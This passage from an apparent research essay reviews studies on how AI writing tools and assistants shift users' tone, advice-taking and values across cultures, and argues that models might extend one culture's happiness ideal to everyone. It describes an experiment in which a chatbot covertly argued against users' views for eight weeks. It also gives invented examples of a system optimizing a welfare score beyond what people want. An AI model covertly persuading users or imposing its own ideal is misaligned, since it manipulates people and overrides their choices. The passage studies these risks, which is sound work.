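Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) report the most direct test of copying across cultures in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online who had each lived their whole lives in one country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key or ignore by typing on.

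The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations.

That figure doesn't show which group moved, so the researchers also compared the texts when only one group had suggestions. Suggestions moved Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American texts 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. Both shifts are small, but the one towards American style is nearly twice as large.

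The result was more striking for the emails. A simple classifier could tell whether an Indian or an American had written an email 82.9% of the time without suggestions, but only 60% of the time with them. That is slightly better than guessing "Indian" every time, which would have been right for about 55% of the emails written with suggestions. People have less reason to mention national dishes or film stars in a request for leave than in the other texts, which suggests that the writing style changed as well as the subject matter.

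The main similarity test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as separate observations, although they come from only 118 people, so the result is less certain than its tiny p-value implies. Suggestions also made texts more alike within each country, so part of the convergence came from everyone accepting the same stock phrases. The Indian participants also took more of their text from the model (53% of characters, against 42% for the Americans), which may partly explain why their writing changed more.

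Agarwal and colleagues did not measure emotional tone, though some of their examples hint at a change. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, called it a time "filled with happiness and warmth". The second description is more openly emotional, but warmth isn't a particularly high-arousal feeling. Participants who had suggestions weren't asked to write again without them, so the experiment can't show whether the style stayed with them.

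### Suggested replies and positive language

Better evidence on emotional tone comes from "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that email and messaging apps let users send with one tap before chat assistants became common. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that tested Google's version while pairs of people discussed a policy issue online.

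In the first experiment, with 219 pairs, researchers randomly assigned who could use smart replies, which made up 14.3% of all messages. When one person used more of them, the other person's messages became more positive, even counting only the messages that the other person had typed. A model's tone could reach people who don't use it this way, but the statistical evidence was only moderately strong (p = .031).

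In the second experiment, each of 291 pairs received positive suggestions, negative suggestions, Google's own suggestions or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions or Google's did, but conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with none. When the researchers removed the suggested messages from the transcripts, the four groups hardly differed. In this experiment, the suggestions changed the tone mainly by supplying some of the sentences, and people showed little sign of changing how they wrote the rest.

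*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examined writing outside the laboratory. It compared petitions from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia written before and after a website added an AI writing tool. The later petitions were modestly more positive, though other changes over the same period could have contributed. The software that scored the petitions, which Hohenstein and colleagues also used, rates text as positive, negative or neutral, so it can't distinguish excitement from contentment.

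Most people start a petition because something is wrong, so a cheerful tone is out of place. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) warns that changing the emotional tone of people's writing could make it harder to mobilize others around genuine grievances. On the petition website, at least, the more positive language did not change the outcomes.

People can accept a suggestion without learning from it, so a change in how they talk without software's help would be better evidence of imitation. Scientific American describes research by Hiromu Yakura, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, on whether words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", are spreading into speech. This suggests that some habits outlast the conversation, but people can pick up new words without becoming more excitable.

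People may also write more cheerfully than they feel, and how much this harms them could depend on their culture. *Research Projects*, from Tsai's Stanford Culture and Emotion Lab, describes preliminary work in which Japanese participants reported expressing unfelt emotions more often than European Americans did, but doing so seemed to harm the European Americans' well-being more. If that holds up, an upbeat writing tool could harm some Americans more than Japanese users, even though it suits the Japanese users less well.

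### Following a model's advice

People can also adopt a model's norms by doing what it recommends. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomized trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to say whether they had followed its advice and how they were feeling.

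Among people who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may both follow more advice and feel better anyway.

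The trial relied on participants' own accounts of what they did, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. It had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also tested only one model in one Western country, so it's unclear whether people in Lagos or Osaka would follow the same advice as readily.

The advice may have changed how people lived even though it produced no lasting gain in well-being. Someone who followed advice to take up running and see more friends could end up with a much busier week but the same well-being score. One of the trial's ten questionnaires recorded pleasantness and arousal separately, but the main analysis combined everything into a single well-being score. A separate analysis of arousal could show whether the advice left people feeling more energetic or calmer.

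People can also change their behaviour without changing their outlook. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let a random half discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. Similarly, someone might accept more invitations on a model's advice and still wish for a quiet evening.

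People don't always follow an AI's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. But rejecting badly justified advice is unlikely to protect people from advice that suits a different culture, because such advice can be fluent and well argued. For example, "Meeting new people will lift your mood" is a good reason for someone who wants their mood lifted in that way.

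### Exposure and conformity

Research on social media suggests that seeing a lot of excitement doesn't simply make people more excited. Hsu, Niiya and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media Users Produce More Affect That Supports Cultural Values*, studied 1,888 Twitter users in the United States and 1,825 in Japan. They tested whether changes in the emotions expressed by the accounts each user followed were associated with later changes in that user's own posts.

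People's posts mostly matched their culture's values. Americans posted more positive than negative content, and Japanese users posted more quiet than energetic content. But the emotions that influenced them most did not match those values. Americans responded most to changes in angry and other energetic negative posts, while Japanese users responded most to changes in excited ones. The pattern held across topics and after the researchers adjusted for how much of each emotion people usually saw.

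The researchers' explanation is that emotions that violate a culture's values attract attention because they are surprising. Stanford University (2021) reports that they call this "affective hijacking" and describes the effect as temporary.

This finding can support opposite predictions about chat assistants. An enthusiastic assistant might affect Japanese users more than American ones because its tone is unusual in Japan. But Japanese users kept posting mostly quiet content despite their reactions to excitement, so a strong momentary response evidently doesn't have to change the local norm. Users may also get used to an assistant that is enthusiastic every day.

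The study was observational, so a football victory or a national holiday could have made both a user and the accounts they followed more excited. It also covered posts by people, many of whom the user may have known or admired. Tsai's group has since run experiments that removed energetic negative posts from Americans' feeds, and found that this improved the users' well-being. Those experiments are better evidence that the emotions people read about affect how they feel, but they tested the effect of seeing less anger rather than more excitement.

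### Slow drift

Concern about models' cultural influence is often about small effects that add up. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of single conversations miss harms from repeated small nudges to people's beliefs and habits.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of accumulation directly. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

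- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, for eight weeks;
- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

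This finding is the best available reason to doubt that a model's background habits steadily change its users, but it isn't decisive because the study was about political views. People may defend an opinion on economic policy more firmly than a preference for lively weekends, or they may hold the preference more deeply because they have had it since childhood. Exposure also differs, since the chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, whereas an assistant's tone is present in every reply.

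Eight weeks is also short compared with how long people may use an assistant. Nothing in the study suggests that an effect of 0.034 standard deviations would keep accumulating at the same rate, but if it did, it would match the gap between European Americans and East Asians in wanting excitement (0.32) after about a year and a half. Ideals seem to change much more slowly than that, judging by the gradual rise in how much European Americans want calm.

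The large effect of the openly persuasive conversation may be more relevant to advice. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into one, but a person who asks how to be happier has started something close to it. On this evidence, a direct recommendation to seek more excitement is more likely to influence people than months of reading a chatbot's exclamation marks.

### What other people come to expect

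A model could change how a culture expects people to express emotion without changing what anyone feels. If most emails in an office became more upbeat, a plain one might seem cold, and people who never use AI would feel some pressure to sound cheerful. Hsu and colleagues note that storybooks, magazines and similar products reflect a culture's emotional values and can also shape them. Text written with AI could work the same way, but none of the experiments on writing tools followed a group long enough to find out.

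If readers come to associate relentless cheerfulness with AI, they might also react against it and start to trust plain writing more. In Hohenstein and colleagues' first experiment, people who used more smart replies came across as more cooperative, but those whose partners suspected them of using smart replies came across as less cooperative. These suspicions were often wrong, and their correlation with actual use was only .22.

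### Whether ideals change

No study has yet measured a change caused by a language model in people's ideal affect, the feelings they want to have. Research on models and emotion has looked at what people write, what they do and how they feel. For example, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette that people temporarily feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) measured life satisfaction and feelings before and after people wrote about gratitude with help from AI. Positive and negative feelings both increased, so the balance between them changed little.

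The closest evidence is the storybook experiment, in which hearing one story shifted preschoolers' preferences for at least a short time. The result may not apply to adults using chatbots, because adults have had decades to form their preferences and using a chatbot differs from hearing a parent read a story.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people in several countries to use a calm or an excitable assistant for some months. Participants would complete the Affect Valuation Index at the start and end of that period, and again after they had stopped using the assistant. It would be hard to judge whether any change was large, because there is no good human benchmark. Comparisons of East Asians with East Asian Americans involve different people, so they don't show how much one person's ideals shift, and Tsai's group still lists as an open question whether an individual's ideals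 change after moving to a new culture.

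## Whether a model would extend one culture's ideal to everyone

A model could apply one culture's ideal of happiness to other people without changing what those people want. It would only need enough influence over how they live. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. Training mostly shows a system ordinary cases, such as a lonely person making friends or an exhausted person getting some rest.
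2. Several ideals of happiness fit those cases equally well.
3. Training still leads the system to favour one ideal, and that ideal belongs to one culture.
4. The system gains influence over many people's welfare and acts in cases where the ideals recommend different things.

If all four are true, people who don't share the ideal would have to live with its results. This could happen without anyone intending it, and ordinary tests might miss it because the system would behave well in every ordinary case.

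### When the parts of happiness separate

The general problem comes from Stuart Armstrong's work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer he co-wrote (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), calls it "model splintering" when the features or concepts a system relies on shift as the world changes. Concept extrapolation is the ability to extend a concept safely from the setting that defined it to a more general one. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of a system that can recognise hot dogs and then sees a new combination of sausage and bread.

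*Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a label for features that usually occur together, such as a sense that life is good, smiling, certain brain chemicals and saying in a survey that one is happy. These features can also occur without each other. Someone with paralysed face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a bored person may click "I'm happy with that interaction" at random.

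The relationship between some of these features already differs between cultures. Judging by Tsai's early experiments, a system that measured happiness by smiles would overestimate how happy European Americans are compared with Asian Americans.

This bias matters more when a system pursues happiness as well as describing it. If its concept of happiness split into excitement and contentment, and only excitement still counted as happiness, the system could sacrifice people's contentment to any other goal.

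Goals can also conflict for the first time after training. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a hypothetical AI that is both a police officer and a social worker. Its training rewards it for making people happy and for enforcing the law, but never includes a case where it must choose between them. When such a case arises, the training data doesn't determine which goal it should choose.

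### An invented example about how much happiness is best

Suppose a system can measure a person's happiness, *h*, from 0 to 100. One ideal says that more is always better:

value = h

The other says that happiness is good up to 75 and that any more makes a life worse:

value = h, if h is 75 or less
value = 150 − h, if h is more than 75

| Happiness | Value if more is always better | Value if 75 is best |
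|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 85 | 85 | 65 |
| 95 | 95 | 55 |

Suppose happiness is measured from 0 to 100. Under one ideal, more happiness is always better, so each level's value equals its score. Under a second ideal, 75 is best, and the value falls by one point for each point above it. The two ideals give the same values up to 75, so if the training data covers only people whose happiness is between 0 and 70, no amount of it can separate them. They differ at higher levels. A score of 95 has a value of 95 under the first ideal and 55 under the second. These numbers are invented, but 75 is in the range where Hornsey and colleagues found most average ideals.

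A system that is unsure might average the two ideals according to how likely each seems. If the first has probability *p*, then above 75:

average value = p × h + (1 − p) × (150 − h) = 150 × (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × h

The average value rises with *h* whenever *p* is above one half. When *p* is 51%, the best level is 100, with an average value of 75.5, compared with 75 for stopping at 75. The system would push everyone to the maximum for an expected gain of half a point, and if the second ideal were right, each person's life would be 25 points worse than if it had stopped at 75. A very slight lean in training could therefore determine the level chosen for everyone.

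The lean might not even come from culture. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests giving each candidate goal this weight:

weight = exp(−misfit with the data − complexity)

Both ideals fit the data perfectly, so their weights depend only on complexity. A straight line is simpler than a line with a bend, and if the bend adds one unit of complexity, "more is always better" gets 73% of the total weight. Real training doesn't use this formula, and what counts as simple depends on how a model represents happiness. But a general bias towards simple rules could look just like a cultural preference for maximum happiness.

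The same post proposes a way to detect the conflict. The system finds the best score each ideal could reach if pursued alone, takes the weighted average of those scores, and subtracts the best score it could reach on the averaged ideal. With equal weights, the result is 0 as long as happiness stays at or below 70. If happiness can go up to 100, the result is (100 + 75) / 2 − 75, or 12.5. The system could then become cautious or ask someone, provided it had already thought of both ideals.

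Judging each outcome by whichever ideal rates it lower is a cautious rule, but it isn't neutral between the two ideals. Here it means stopping at 75, which is exactly what the second ideal recommends. That protects people from too much happiness if the second ideal is right, but leaves them 25 points short if the first is right.

### An invented example about excitement and calm

Suppose a woman has 20 free hours a week. She spends some on exciting things, some on calm things, and wastes the rest. One ideal weights excitement at 0.6 and calm at 0.4, and the other reverses the weights. In every training case, somebody replaces wasted hours with exciting ones, calm ones or both, which is an improvement under both ideals.

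Once she has no wasted hours left, each extra hour of excitement means one less hour of calm. What the system should do then depends on the weights and on whether each further hour of the same kind adds as much value as the last. The table compares two versions. In the first, value is the weighted sum of the hours. In the second, it is the weighted sum of their logarithms, so each further hour of the same kind adds less.

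| | Plan if excitement matters more | Plan if calm matters more | Cost of getting the wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour counts equally | 20 hours exciting, 0 calm | 0 hours exciting, 20 calm | Like losing 6.7 free hours a week |
| Extra hours count for less | 12 hours exciting, 8 calm | 8 hours exciting, 12 calm | Like losing 1.6 free hours a week |

The last column shows how many free hours she would give up to get her own best plan instead of the other one. That number is about four times higher in the first version, although the weights are the same. A modest difference in ideals, like the one between European Americans and East Asians, does serious damage only if the system pursues its preferred feeling without limit.

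### Whether ordinary cases leave the ideal open

The first premise is doubtful for pretraining. A large model's pretraining data probably includes Buddhist teachings on craving, novels about bored rich people, and psychology papers on the feelings people in different cultures want, all of which cover cases where ideals conflict. The premise fits preference training better, because many requests there are everyday ones, and judges with very different ideals will approve of a reply that helps a miserable person feel better.

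Conflicting ideals are also common, since many people in Krys and colleagues' newer survey did not want to be any happier. An assistant that encouraged them to seek more happiness would be applying an ideal they don't share.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that the same examples can teach different values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to express particular preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they like affordable things or because they like American things. Before the cheese training, they trained each copy on synthetic documents that explained the preferences in one of these two ways.

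The two copies were trained on identical cheese examples but generalized differently. The copy also trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents without the cheese examples adopted the values less strongly.

This supports the second premise and shows how the third could be true, because the text a model has already been trained on can determine how it generalizes from ambiguous examples. However, Li and colleagues wrote their documents to explain the model's own values. American novels and advice columns don't explain why a model gives the answers it does, so their influence could be weaker or less consistent.

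### Knowing an ideal and acting on it

A model can know about many cultures' ideals and still act on only one, and more cultural knowledge would not fix that. *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities*, Armstrong's more recent account of the problem, warns that an AI could work out the values people would have wanted it to have and still follow different ones.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models' survey answers with those of several countries. American values dominated the models' default answers. None of the models, including the two Chinese ones, strongly matched China, even when told to answer as someone from there. The models may have lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. Failure to use it is plausible for some models, since Daryani and colleagues found that current models can estimate fairly well how countries differ.

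A model can answer a survey consistently without having the objective its answers suggest. An objective is something a system steers towards in many different situations, including when nobody asks about it. A model could say that leisure is very important and never help anyone get more of it. Contreras found almost no relationship between how models described themselves and how they behaved, which is a good reason not to infer a goal from a questionnaire.

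Conflicts between values are a better test. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced models to trade one principle off against another. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI set different priorities. All four companies are American or American-owned, so a shared background evidently doesn't make models resolve conflicts the same way. The researchers also found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in developers' written guidelines for model behavior, so a developer that tried to specify how a model should treat happiness could easily leave gaps.

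Models may not extend any ideal consistently. Armstrong argues that language models lack "strong generalisation", the ability to keep track of what matters in an unfamiliar situation. He described a plucked chicken to Claude Fable 5 as a small, pale, stupid fellow, and the model concluded that the fellow was human. Similarly, a model might judge a busy week by its description instead of by an ideal, approving if the week is described as "full of life" and disapproving if the same week is described as "packed".

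Commenters on the post disputed how large this weakness is. One suggested that the chicken example mostly shows how little information a short description contains, and another that people exaggerate how much worse than humans models are at generalizing. A single trick question can't resolve the dispute, but Armstrong also has an argument that doesn't depend on current models being weak. A system can check its beliefs about the world against what happens, but *Value generalisation theory of change* points out that extending values involves moral choices, which observation alone can't settle. Even if a much more capable model could predict exactly how happy each plan would make someone, it couldn't learn from those predictions how happy that person should be.

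### Advising one person and optimizing for many

An adviser's influence is limited because the person can ignore the advice or explain that they wanted something quieter. If an assistant suggests a party to someone who would rather read, that person can correct it in one more message. People who don't notice the mismatch are less protected, but they still decide what to do.

When a system optimizes a measure of welfare for a whole population, the people affected have no conversation in which to object. Suppose a government asks it to plan working hours, public events and housing to raise average life satisfaction. In the first invented example, moving a million people from 75 to 95 would count as a gain of 20 points each, even for those who think 75 is best.

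In that case, the ideal would come from the measure. The system could understand every culture perfectly and still push people past the level they want, because the people who chose the measure had decided that a higher score is always better. The third premise, that training favours one culture's ideal, would not be necessary.

Krys and colleagues note that by 2018 many countries kept national accounts of well-being, most of them based on life satisfaction. They conclude that treating maximum happiness as a universal goal could cause problems when governments build policy on it.

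Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional assistant mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. They suggest evaluating it with established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and eventually training on follow-up measures if those prove valid. But in every country in Krys and colleagues' newer survey, the average ideal for life satisfaction was below the top of the scale.

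Anderson and colleagues recognise that their proposal could impose contested values. They answer that users would choose the mode, see its reasons when it disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. Their safeguards would work much better for an adviser than for a system planning a city, because residents can't each switch to another mode.

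Today's assistants fall between the two cases. Each user gets a separate answer, but the same few models write the answers for many people. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. It warns of a "values chokepoint" if one institution builds a single set of values into a model before anyone else can adapt it. A small bias in the advice could then affect many lives, even if no system is optimizing for a population.

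### Three possible outcomes

If a model did extend one ideal to everyone, that ideal wouldn't have to be American. The table gives three possibilities and the evidence that would favour each.

| Outcome | What the system would do | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| An American ideal | Give excitement about as much weight as Americans do, whoever the user is | When excitement and calm compete, its choices match Americans' better than other groups', in every language |
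| A uniform maximum | Seek as much of every pleasant feeling as possible and as little sadness as possible | It rates all pleasant feelings near the top and never treats a level of happiness as enough |
| An ideal fitted to each user | Find out what each person wants and work towards that | It recommends different lives to two people from the same country who want different things, and asks when it can't tell |

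The evidence that models favor an American ideal comes mostly from survey answers about other values. Tests about feelings fit that claim less well. GPT-4o rated calm well above excitement, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less exuberant during training. A good test would also need to be very precise, because European Americans and East Asians differ only slightly in how much they prefer calm to excitement, and a small change in a question's wording could easily shift a model's answers by more than that.

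Hu and colleagues collected high ratings for both excitement and calm, which is more direct evidence for a uniform maximum, but the ceiling effect limits what these ratings show. A person can rate both 5 out of 5 without having decided how to divide their time between them.

A uniform maximum would not match any country's average ideal in the surveys. The woman in the second invented example also couldn't follow it, because she can't spend all 20 hours on excitement and all 20 on calm. A system with this ideal would have to choose between them, and its choice might reveal a more American or more East Asian preference that didn't show in its ratings.

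Most people would probably want an assistant to fit its ideal of happiness to each user, but current evidence can't establish that models do this. A model that gives Japanese users calmer advice may only be applying a stereotype of Japan. To show that it fits its advice to the individual, researchers would have to compare users who share a nationality but want different things. Fitting each user is also harder when a decision affects many people, such as whether a town keeps its square quiet or holds a nightly festival there.

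### Whether some ideals are better founded

The argument so far depends on the premise that extending one ideal to everyone would be a mistake. A universalist would disagree if the ideal were a good one. On this view, cultures can be wrong about happiness, as they can about medicine, and people would benefit from a system that helped them towards a better ideal.

Part of the universalist case is that some ideals depend on factual beliefs. Someone may want only moderate happiness because they believe good luck attracts misfortune, and evidence could show that this belief is false. If they then wanted more happiness, their old ideal would have been a mistake by their own standards.

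Universalists could also draw on Krys and colleagues' explanation for high ideals. If people in harsher environments learned to aim lower because survival took most of their effort, their modest ideals may be an adaptation to hardship, since people often stop wanting what they can't have. A system that respected such ideals could leave poor people with less just because they had learned to expect little.

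Universalists can also point to agreement between cultures. Almost everyone in Krys and colleagues' survey thought it ideal to be at least a little happy. Laukkonen and colleagues, who favour pluralism, list several values that recur widely: safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life and belonging to a moral community.

A universalist wouldn't automatically favour the Western ideal. Given Ford's results, they could conclude that Americans should learn from East Asians how to pursue happiness. Better evidence might even support preferring calm to excitement for everyone.

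Pluralists reply that removing factual errors would still leave several reasonable ideals. Buddhist traditions describe a good life as freedom from craving, Confucian traditions emphasise harmony and duty to others, and Aristotle emphasised virtuous activity. People who hold these ideals disagree about what happiness is for, and better forecasts of how each life would feel wouldn't settle that disagreement. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that optimising a single proxy such as happiness could distort the lives it is meant to improve, since good lives can include struggle and even suffering.

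If hardship explains low ideals, then mild winters and long growing seasons explain high ones, and neither origin shows which ideal is right. Many people in Hornsey and colleagues' studies also chose moderation for a perfect world. Hardship may still have shaped their ideals, but this choice is evidence against the idea that they would want the maximum as soon as they could have it.

If happiness is only one part of well-being, as Krys and colleagues propose, a system would also need information about how much each part matters to someone before it could determine whether their life had improved.

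Pluralism isn't neutral either, as Laukkonen and colleagues partly concede. They write that every attempt at alignment has a cultural vantage point, and that some people will find the result harmful. Their solution is to let users define flourishing for themselves. This is less intrusive than choosing for them, but someone who believes that parents or religious teachers should guide such decisions may see it as an individualist ideal.

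Careful thought may not remove the disagreement. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* compares extending a concept to unfamiliar cases with the way a model generalizes beyond its training data, and notes that philosophers who weigh the same intuitions can still reach different answers. For AI systems, the case for pluralism is stronger at the upper end of happiness than at the lower end, because nearly every tradition supports relieving misery. Moving contented people from 75 to 95 requires a reason to think that they, and not just the system's designers, would consider this an improvement.

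### An experiment that would test extrapolation

Researchers could test the argument directly by combining the cheese experiment with an idea from *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*. That benchmark uses pictures of faces with a word written on them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY", so the labels don't show whether the task is to recognise expressions or to read the word. The system is meant to produce both interpretations and then ask a person which one is right.

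An experiment on happiness could work as follows:

1. Write several thousand examples of advice that helps unhappy people become fairly happy. Check that every example fits all the ideals under study: more is always better, moderate happiness is best, excitement matters more, and calm matters more.
2. Take identical copies of an open base model. Give each copy documents that explain the examples in terms of one ideal. Give one further copy unrelated documents of the same length.
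3. Train all the copies on the same examples.
4. Test them on cases where the ideals conflict. A contented person could become happier still at no cost, or someone with a full week could swap a quiet evening for a lively one. Use several wordings and languages, without naming a culture.
5. Have people in several countries answer the same test questions.

If the copies gave different answers according to their documents, that would show that ordinary cases don't determine the ideal. If they all gave the same answer, the examples or the original pretraining would already have determined it.

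The copy with unrelated documents matters most because it would show which ideal a model extends when nobody has explained the examples to it. If its answers matched Americans' better than other people's, that would be evidence for the American outcome. If it picked more of everything until forced to choose, that would favour the uniform maximum. Repeating the comparison with base models trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese text would help show whether the language of the training text matters.

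A control could help distinguish the effect of culture from a model's tendency to extend simple patterns. The researchers would invent a quantity that no culture has an opinion about, such as the "zeb" of an imaginary machine, and train a copy of the model on examples where more zeb is better, up to a value of 70. If the model assumed that 95 was better still, it would be extending the pattern in the examples. If it did the same for happiness, the researchers could not attribute that result to American text.

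The test should include actions as well as advice. In one version, the model would advise a single person. In another, it would divide a town's budget between a festival and a quiet park, with the goal of raising the town's average happiness score. If the model recommended moderation to individuals but maximized the score for the town, its advice would be a poor guide to what it would do with more power. The researchers should also record how often the model identified the conflict and asked the residents what they wanted.

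## What adapting to a user's culture can and cannot fix

The quickest way to make an assistant suit a user better is to change its tone. ChatGPT's settings for warmth and enthusiasm let someone in Osaka make it sound less excited without waiting for OpenAI to change the default. But these settings change tone rather than advice, so a calm-sounding assistant can still recommend going to three parties a week.

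Other remedies are meant to change what the assistant recommends. They are, roughly from the lightest intervention to the heaviest, naming the user's country, writing in the user's language, searching for a better prompt, and training the model on local data. Researchers have mostly tested them with survey questions about values, so there is much more evidence on whether they help with religion than with happiness.

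### Naming the user's country

Tao and colleagues tried this on their five GPT models by giving the imaginary respondent a nationality. GPT-4o's answers moved closer to the local ones in 71.0% of countries and territories, and GPT-4 Turbo's in 81.3%. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance on the cultural map fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for Finland, which GPT-4o had nearly matched without being given a nationality, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Taiwan it rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

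Later models also had mixed results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, naming the country reduced seven of eight models' total distance from six countries, but the United States remained the best match and the results for France were worse than expected.

The best evidence on recent models comes from Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models for 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and English in Kenya. They then measured how much each kind of prompt helped:

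gain = distance of default English answer from local answers − distance of new answer from local answers

Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative gain means the prompt made the match worse. The table shows the wording for Jordan as an example, but the figures are averages over all 13 pairs.

| Prompt, in the local language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
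| The question alone | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Jordan" | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Jordan" | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country worked about equally well. For GPT-5.4, it cut the distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the model gave a single answer each time while people disagree. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, the best possible single answer is still 0.4 away.

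"I am from Jordan" is the closest of the four to what real users write, and it helped much less. It changed GPT-5.4's answers by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer to the local ones. This may not be a failure, because the prompt then asked for the option that best matched the model's own view, and an assistant doesn't have to change its opinion about God because a user is Jordanian. Whether it changes its advice matters more, but survey questions can't test that.

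The gains were largest for countries that differ from the English-speaking world in well-known ways. Jordan improved most in three of the four models. GPT-5.4's forecasts gained only 0.025 for the United States and 0.010 for Britain, and Qwen's got worse for both. All four models did well on religion but poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed China's unusually high trust.

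This is discouraging for adapting to the feelings that people in a culture want to have. European Americans and East Asians differ only modestly in how much they want to feel excited, and far fewer people have written about that difference than about religion in the Middle East. Wedgwood and colleagues can't settle the matter because they left out questions about happiness and life satisfaction, reasoning that a model has no life of its own to rate.

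### Writing in the user's language

When language was the only clue to the user's culture (first row of the table), three of the four models gave answers slightly further from local opinion than their English answers. One reason may be that a language doesn't identify a country. An Arabic speaker could be from Egypt, Jordan or Morocco, and an English speaker could be from Kenya.

Language can still change answers about feelings. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Chinese prompts shifted the ratings slightly further towards calm. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged a friend's depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when the same situation was described in English rather than Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar pattern in people.

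A bilingual user could therefore get different advice about the same low mood depending on which language they use. It is hard to call the Chinese answer an improvement just because it fits Chinese attitudes better, since some depressed people need treatment whichever language they describe their mood in.

### Optimized prompts

Instead of writing "You are a citizen of Jordan" and hoping for the best, a developer can have software search for a better instruction. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this for five open models, using the ten questions behind the cultural map:

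1. A second model proposes several instructions for answering as a person from a given country.
2. The target model answers the ten questions under each instruction.
3. The software keeps the instruction that brings the answers closest to the real positions of a training set of countries.
4. The researchers test that instruction on countries that played no part in the search.

The table gives the average distance from a country's real position on the map. The last column shows the results for the best search method tested, with a large model proposing the instructions.

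| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Prompt optimization outperformed the hand-written prompt for four of the five models, and the improvement for Llama 4 was large. This result depended on having a capable model propose the instructions. When a very small model proposed them, the same search method did worse than the hand-written prompt for three of the five models.

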